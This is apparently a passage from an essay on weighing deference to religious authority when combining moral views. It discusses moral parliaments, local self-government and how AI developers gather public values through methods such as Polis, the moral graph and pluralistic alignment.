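A moral parliament would give each tradition seats and let the delegates negotiate. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the idea for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. In one version, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide every vote, with an option that gets 40% of the votes having a 40% chance of winning.

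The imaginary lottery gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose a secular group has 60 seats and a religious group has 40. Getting its way on whether shops close on the holy day is worth 8 points to the religious group and 2 to the secular group. For whether a bar may open, the values are reversed. By majority vote, the secular group wins both questions and gets 10 points, while the religious group gets nothing. A lottery weighted by seats would give them an expected 6 and 4 points. If each group gives way on the question it cares less about, both get 8.

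A discount would matter less here than in a simple vote. If the religious group lost half its seats, the secular group would hold 75% of the remaining seats and could expect 7.5 points from the lottery, so it would still prefer the deal.

The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for a tradition. If the priest appoints the delegates, he also controls the seats his parish gets by counting Anna and the members who privately disagree with him. If the members elect the delegates, Maria will vote as he tells her, but the others can vote as they like.

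Local self-government avoids some of these disputes by leaving more decisions to communities. Maria's parish could fast together while the next town holds a barbecue. This is fair to members only if they can leave, as Benedict's monks can, but children usually can't. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should consider what the children wanted, since one of them might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut. Local control also can't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as what the most powerful AI systems may do.

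### How AI developers consult the public

Some AI researchers already collect values from the public, and their methods treat deference in different ways, though the researchers don't mention this. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that groups voters with similar opinions, and preferred rules that had support in every group. Polis scores a rule by roughly multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A rule with 60% support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% in one group and 10% in the other scores 0.09.

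Under this method, a rule that the chatbot should respect people's religious duties might do well, but a rule that it should teach what priests say would probably fail, even without discounting church members' votes, because people outside the church would vote against it.

An alternative to discounting deference is to ask people for their reasons, as Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman did when they tested a method called the moral graph on 500 Americans in 2024. One of the test questions was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer asked each participant what they would pay attention to in such a situation, to find the values behind their slogans and rules. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and those judgments determined which values the graph favored. About 89% thought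 the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

The interview would suit Anna, who can say what she hopes to learn from the priest. Maria might find that it turned "do what the priest says" into something more general, such as seeking guidance from people with experience. Judgments about wisdom also depend on who makes them. Ethiopians might see a move from independence to obedience as growing up, while Swedes might see it as a step backward.

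More recent projects have included people in more countries. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers and compared their views with its rules for its models. The company made the final decision on the resulting proposals, adopting some and declining others.

Another option is to avoid combining everyone's values into one set of answers. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described several kinds of pluralistic alignment in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable views, reflect the distribution of views in a population, or adopt whichever perspective a user asks for. With the last kind, Maria could have an assistant that reminds her of her priest's teaching, while Anna could have one that questions it. This accommodates deference in a person's own life, but it doesn't settle what an AI system should do when its actions affect both Maria and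 Anna.

All these methods depend on offering people an option that matches their own view. The *Community Alignment* project (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. Developers often learn what people want by asking them to choose between a model's answers, but they learn little when the answers are all alike. If every answer advises Maria to think it over and decide for herself, she can't show by picking one that she would rather ask her priest.
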